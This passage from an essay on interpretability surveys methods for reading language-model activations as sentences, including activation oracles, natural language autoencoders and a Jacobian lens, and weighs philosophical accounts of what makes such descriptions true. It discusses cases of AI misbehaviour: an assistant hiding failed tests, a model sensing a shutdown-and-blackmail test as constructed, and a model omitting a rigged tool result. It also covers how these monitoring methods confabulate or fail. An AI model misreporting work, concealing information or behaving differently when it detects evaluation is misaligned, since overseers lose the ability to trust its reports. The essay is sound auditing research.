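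Williams is unsure how much the question of intentions will matter for practical safety. It matters most to an auditor when different answers call for different remedies, as they do for the assistant with a habit and the assistant with a secret. If a company would withdraw either assistant until it stopped misreporting tests, it can make that decision without a theory of intention.

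## Reading activations out as sentences

To find out whether a coding assistant is hiding failed tests, an auditor would ideally read a list of its goals and judgements. Chalmers calls such a list a thought log. Under the name of propositional interpretability, he proposes to explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes, and his main challenge to researchers is to build a program that lists a network's attitudes as they change. The program would start from the facts about the network's computation, and perhaps about its surroundings. In his example, a system is about to move its queen in a game of chess:

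| Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | If I move my queen to f8, I will win |
| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

Credence means degree of belief, so the system gives the second proposition a probability of 80%.

A list of active concepts isn't enough, as the "kill humans" example showed, and neither is a list of propositions. If the system were only supposing "I move my queen to f8", it might be considering the move before rejecting it.

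No log could be complete, because a system that believes Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and so on endlessly. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the active or most significant attitudes. He would also like a log to show the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

Earlier methods do only part of this. A probe tests propositions that somebody has thought of in advance, while a sparse autoencoder can reveal things nobody expected but mostly finds concepts rather than propositions. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, a list of its concepts doesn't show who lives where. Chalmers describes a partial solution by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name goes with which country. Their method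 could then output LivesIn(Greg, Italy), but it covers only the kinds of proposition that the researchers chose.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A more flexible approach is to train one language model to describe another's activations. In LatentQA, as Barez and colleagues explain it, researchers first give the target model a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and record its activations. Another language model writes questions and answers to go with the prompt, such as "What persona does the model have?" and "A pirate". The researchers then train a language model, called a verbaliser, to answer each question from the recorded activations.

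In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text around an activation. Each added task helped the verbalisers, which they call activation oracles, answer kinds of question far from their training. In one demonstration, the target model had learned to play Taboo, giving clues to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the secret word and the model's goal.

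An oracle can answer correctly without reading the state we are interested in. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If the target has already given the clues "leaves" and "trunk", an oracle that recovers them could guess "tree", just as the other player is supposed to. Researchers could rule this out by using only activations from before the first clue.

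### Turning a description back into activations

LatentQA also needs training examples with known answers, and nobody has such answers about the hidden goals of ordinary models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by training two models together.

1. The verbaliser receives an activation h from the target model and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs.
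2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
3. Training changes both models to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.

Both models start as copies of the target, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. The verbaliser initially writes nonsense, so the researchers first train it to summarise the text that the target has read, using summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. At this stage the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, rising to 60–80% by the end of training.

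The distance in the third step doesn't depend on whether the description is true, or even readable. The descriptions stay in English because of the early training on summaries and a penalty for drifting away from it.

The researchers tried the method on the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, the model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

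The best evidence for the method comes from early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the message reached the word "vodka", its first plausible hint of Russia. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They could check this by searching the training data, and they found such examples.

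### False details and borrowed text

The descriptions also contain false claims about the text given to the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of these confabulations substantial and report that it stayed roughly flat through training. When the text was about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more likely to be true.

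An auditor can catch these mistakes by reading the text, but she can't use it to check a claim about what the model was planning. The published error analysis doesn't cover such claims either.

A good reconstruction may not depend on the claims that interest the auditor. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version whose verbaliser read activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions contained, on average, a run of 11.2 tokens copied word for word from the text, compared with 2.8 for the usual version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full method. This makes sense, because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's own layers and will compute similar activations if it reads the same words. But the auditor learns nothing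 new from copied text, which she could have read in the transcript.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is general. Training rewards descriptions for picking out an activation, whether or not they are right about what it does. Suppose a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space, in which case the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

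Some experimental evidence supports this. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether one published autoencoder's reconstructor placed the autoencoder's descriptions closer to the original activation than rival descriptions. It did so in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with rivals that had a single false claim written in. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true, although verbalisers are known to confabulate.

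A useful log entry has to be informative as well as true. As Denamganaï notes, "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. He measures how informative a description is by −log μ, where μ is the share of activations it is true of. With base-2 logarithms, a description true of every activation scores 0 bits, and one true of one activation in a thousand scores about 10.

### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

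The most important use so far has been to look for signs that a model thinks it is being tested when it doesn't say so. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model didn't blackmail Kyle, and it didn't mention a test in its written reasoning. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

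Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed as expected between different kinds of conversation. Mentions of testing were more common in evaluations than in conversations with real users, and less common when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracked artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would produce the same results. They are right that these comparisons don't distinguish such a state from a belief about being tested, just as most datasets for truth probes don't distinguish what is true from what is widely believed. A better test would use cases where the format of a message doesn't match its purpose. For example, if a student pastes in an exam question because she wants help, the message looks like a benchmark although nobody is testing the model.

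The researchers sampled 50 positions in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the description at any of them mentioned a test. If one description in a hundred mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, these mistakes alone would cause about 40% of transcripts to be counted as aware. The difference between the percentages for evaluations and ordinary conversations is therefore better evidence than either percentage alone.

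Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and confirming them by other methods. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious and says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a Jacobian lens to read activations without training a second model to write about them. The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. Moving the activations slightly along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these directions by measuring how small changes at one layer affect the final layer and averaging the results over a thousand texts. The average identifies what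 a state disposes the model to say in general, rather than its effect in one sentence.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the model's value along the "spider" direction with its value along the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate steps took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the number, and not that the "spider" direction already contained the answer "8".

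The researchers call the combinations of a few of these directions the J-space. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To see how much it matters, they found the directions for various concepts by other methods, split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped the two parts separately:

| Task | Share of variance in the J-space | Success when swapping the J-space part | Success when swapping the remainder |
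|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model was told to think of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a question with an unstated step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

Success in the first task meant that the new item was among the model's five most likely words, while in the second the new answer had to be the most likely one.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models have a small set of representations that they can report and reason with, and do much more processing that they can't report or reason with. They compare this set with the global workspace, which comes from a proposal in neuroscience that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say that the study changed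 during their discussions with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions.

The link with what models output comes partly from the method, which looks for directions that make the model output certain words. It is more surprising that these directions also matter for reasoning. But the J-space doesn't affect everything the model does. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named García Márquez as a famous author in that language. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

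The lens produces lists of words, so it doesn't yet give Chalmers the propositions he wants. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". An auditor who saw only those two words in an unfamiliar model couldn't tell whether the model was planning a trick or had noticed someone else planning one.

### Naming an injected concept

Researchers can also prompt a model to describe its own activations. To test whether its descriptions are accurate, they can add the direction for a concept to the activations, tell the model that someone may have implanted a thought, and ask what it notices. Jack Lindsey found in 2025 that models can sometimes name the concept.

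Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this test. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model was processing the question, the model named lightning at the right point in its reply and not earlier, so the injection hadn't simply made it output the word at every opportunity. The model named the injected concept in most trials. The part of a concept's direction inside the J-space worked nearly as well as the full lens direction, while the remainder seldom worked, even at several times the strength.

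They also noticed that if they began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, without injecting anything, the most likely next word was "elephant". A model that says "elephant" after someone injects that concept may therefore be giving its default answer. Anyone running the test needs to know how often the model gives each answer without an injection.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald reported in 2026 that noticing a change differs from knowing its content. Someone can come home sure that something in the kitchen has moved but be unable to say what. Suppose a model reports a change after 40 of 100 injections and never reports one without an injection, but names the right concept only twice. Its report that something has changed is reliable, but there is little reason to trust its claim that the thought is about lightning, even if both appear in the same fluent sentence.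 If researchers write the claim of detection for the model, as in the elephant example, they can test whether it names the right concept but not whether it noticed anything.

### What makes a log entry correct

Even if a model always named the injected concept, that would not settle what makes a sentence about its activations true. In the 1970s, philosophers asked a similar question about people. David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson had posed a harder version, in which the interpreter knows only the person's behaviour. Chalmers adds a version for AI, in which the interpreter knows the network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

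According to interpretationism, Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones he has on the best overall interpretation of him. Chalmers counts Davidson and Daniel Dennett among its defenders, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have recently proposed a version called objective interpretationism. On a rival view, each internal state has a content of its own, which might depend on what information the state carries and how the system uses the state. A log entry is then correct if the system has a state with the content given in the entry and uses that state as described there.

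An auditor would look for different evidence depending on which of these views they held. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. They mentioned deception only at the point where it gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

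If states have their own contents, the auditor should look for one state that represents the tool's result and another that represents the aim of concealing it. The researchers used a separate method to look for something like the first, and found a feature for "ends in 92" competing with a stronger one for "ends in 91". An interpretationist would also want to know what the model does in other situations. If it admits the disagreement as soon as a user asks, concealment is a poor interpretation. For an interpretationist, a description of a single activation could be useful evidence, but it could never establish by itself whether the model is concealing the result.

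The Spanish passage is harder for both views. After the swap, the model labels the passage as French, gives "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" in the passage's language, and then continues the passage in Spanish. An interpretationist has to find beliefs that make sense of this behavior, but no single belief about the language fits all of it, so there may be no fact about which one the model has. That may be acceptable, since we shouldn't expect a model's attitudes to be coherent after researchers have interfered with it.

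If states have their own contents, we can log that one state represents the passage as French while others represent it as Spanish. But the word "Spanish" also appeared in the lens when the undisturbed model was simply continuing the passage, and swapping it there made no difference. A log based on the lens would include the entry "the passage is in Spanish" at that point. The entry might be true, but it would be wrong to give it as the reason the model wrote in Spanish.

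Chalmers doesn't think we have a complete theory of what gives mental states their content. He observes that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate. Many philosophers now combine the two. Combining them also seems sensible when judging the sentences that verbalisers produce, because a description can fit what causes a state and still be wrong about what the state does.

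### Whether refined attitudes answer Stich's objection

Stich would object to the idea of a thought log, since he thought whether someone believes something depends on who is asking and why. Chalmers has three replies to people who want to drop propositional attitudes from the study of AI, though he doesn't address this objection specifically.

Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms and expects researchers to develop more precise ones, which he calls generalised propositional attitudes. These don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70, even if it doesn't believe or want anything. He suspects that there are several notions close to belief, and that disputes about which of them is *really* belief are partly about words.

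This works well for the attitude half of a log entry. In the Spanish case, researchers could define one kind of judgement by its effect on the model's answers to questions, and another by its effect on how the model continues a text. With these definitions, which would not change with the conversation, they would agree that after the swap the model judges the passage to be French in the first sense and Spanish in the second.

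It works less well for the proposition. Mrs T has forgotten what death is, so whatever we call her attitude, we still have to decide whether its content is that McKinley was assassinated. Chalmers would generalise contents too, and allows for maps, sets of possible worlds and new notation. A map would be a natural way to write down the state of Othello-GPT's board, but it wouldn't settle whether the network represents a board or a list of moves.

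In Lewis's suggested format for recording Karl's attitudes, each entry states that Karl believes or desires, to some degree and at some time, the proposition that a certain sentence expresses in a certain context. Including the context settles what words like "here" refer to on each occasion. It doesn't solve Stich's problem, because in his examples the standard for "believes" changes too. A log could also state that standard, for instance by recording that Mrs T believes McKinley was assassinated as far as choosing between two buttons is concerned. Such entries would be precise, but they would convey much less than "believes" usually does.

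Chalmers's second reply is that explanations without attitudes miss generalisations. Gurnee and colleagues give a good example, though it involves a concept rather than a full proposition. They swapped the directions for "France" and "China" in prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and the model gave the answers for China. We can describe the swap formally, and it is the same in every prompt. But someone who didn't know that the directions stood for countries would have no reason to expect "Beijing" in one case and "Asia" in another.

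The generalisation is rough. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. This supports Chalmers's claim that descriptions of content are useful for prediction. But how well they predict depends on the subject, so they aren't independent of context.

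The third reply is explanatory pluralism, which Williams and colleagues also apply to ways of dividing a network into parts. Chalmers claims only that attitudes are useful for many purposes. If so, it is not a serious problem that the right ascription varies with the purpose.

It is more of a problem for a thought log, which many people may read for different reasons. Suppose a state in Opus 4.6 is active on nearly all safety tests and also on exam questions that students paste in. "This looks like an exam" is a good log entry for an engineer who wants to know why the model answers students so formally. But an auditor who wants to know whether the model behaves well only under observation needs to know whether it judges that someone is testing it, and the entry would not tell her that.
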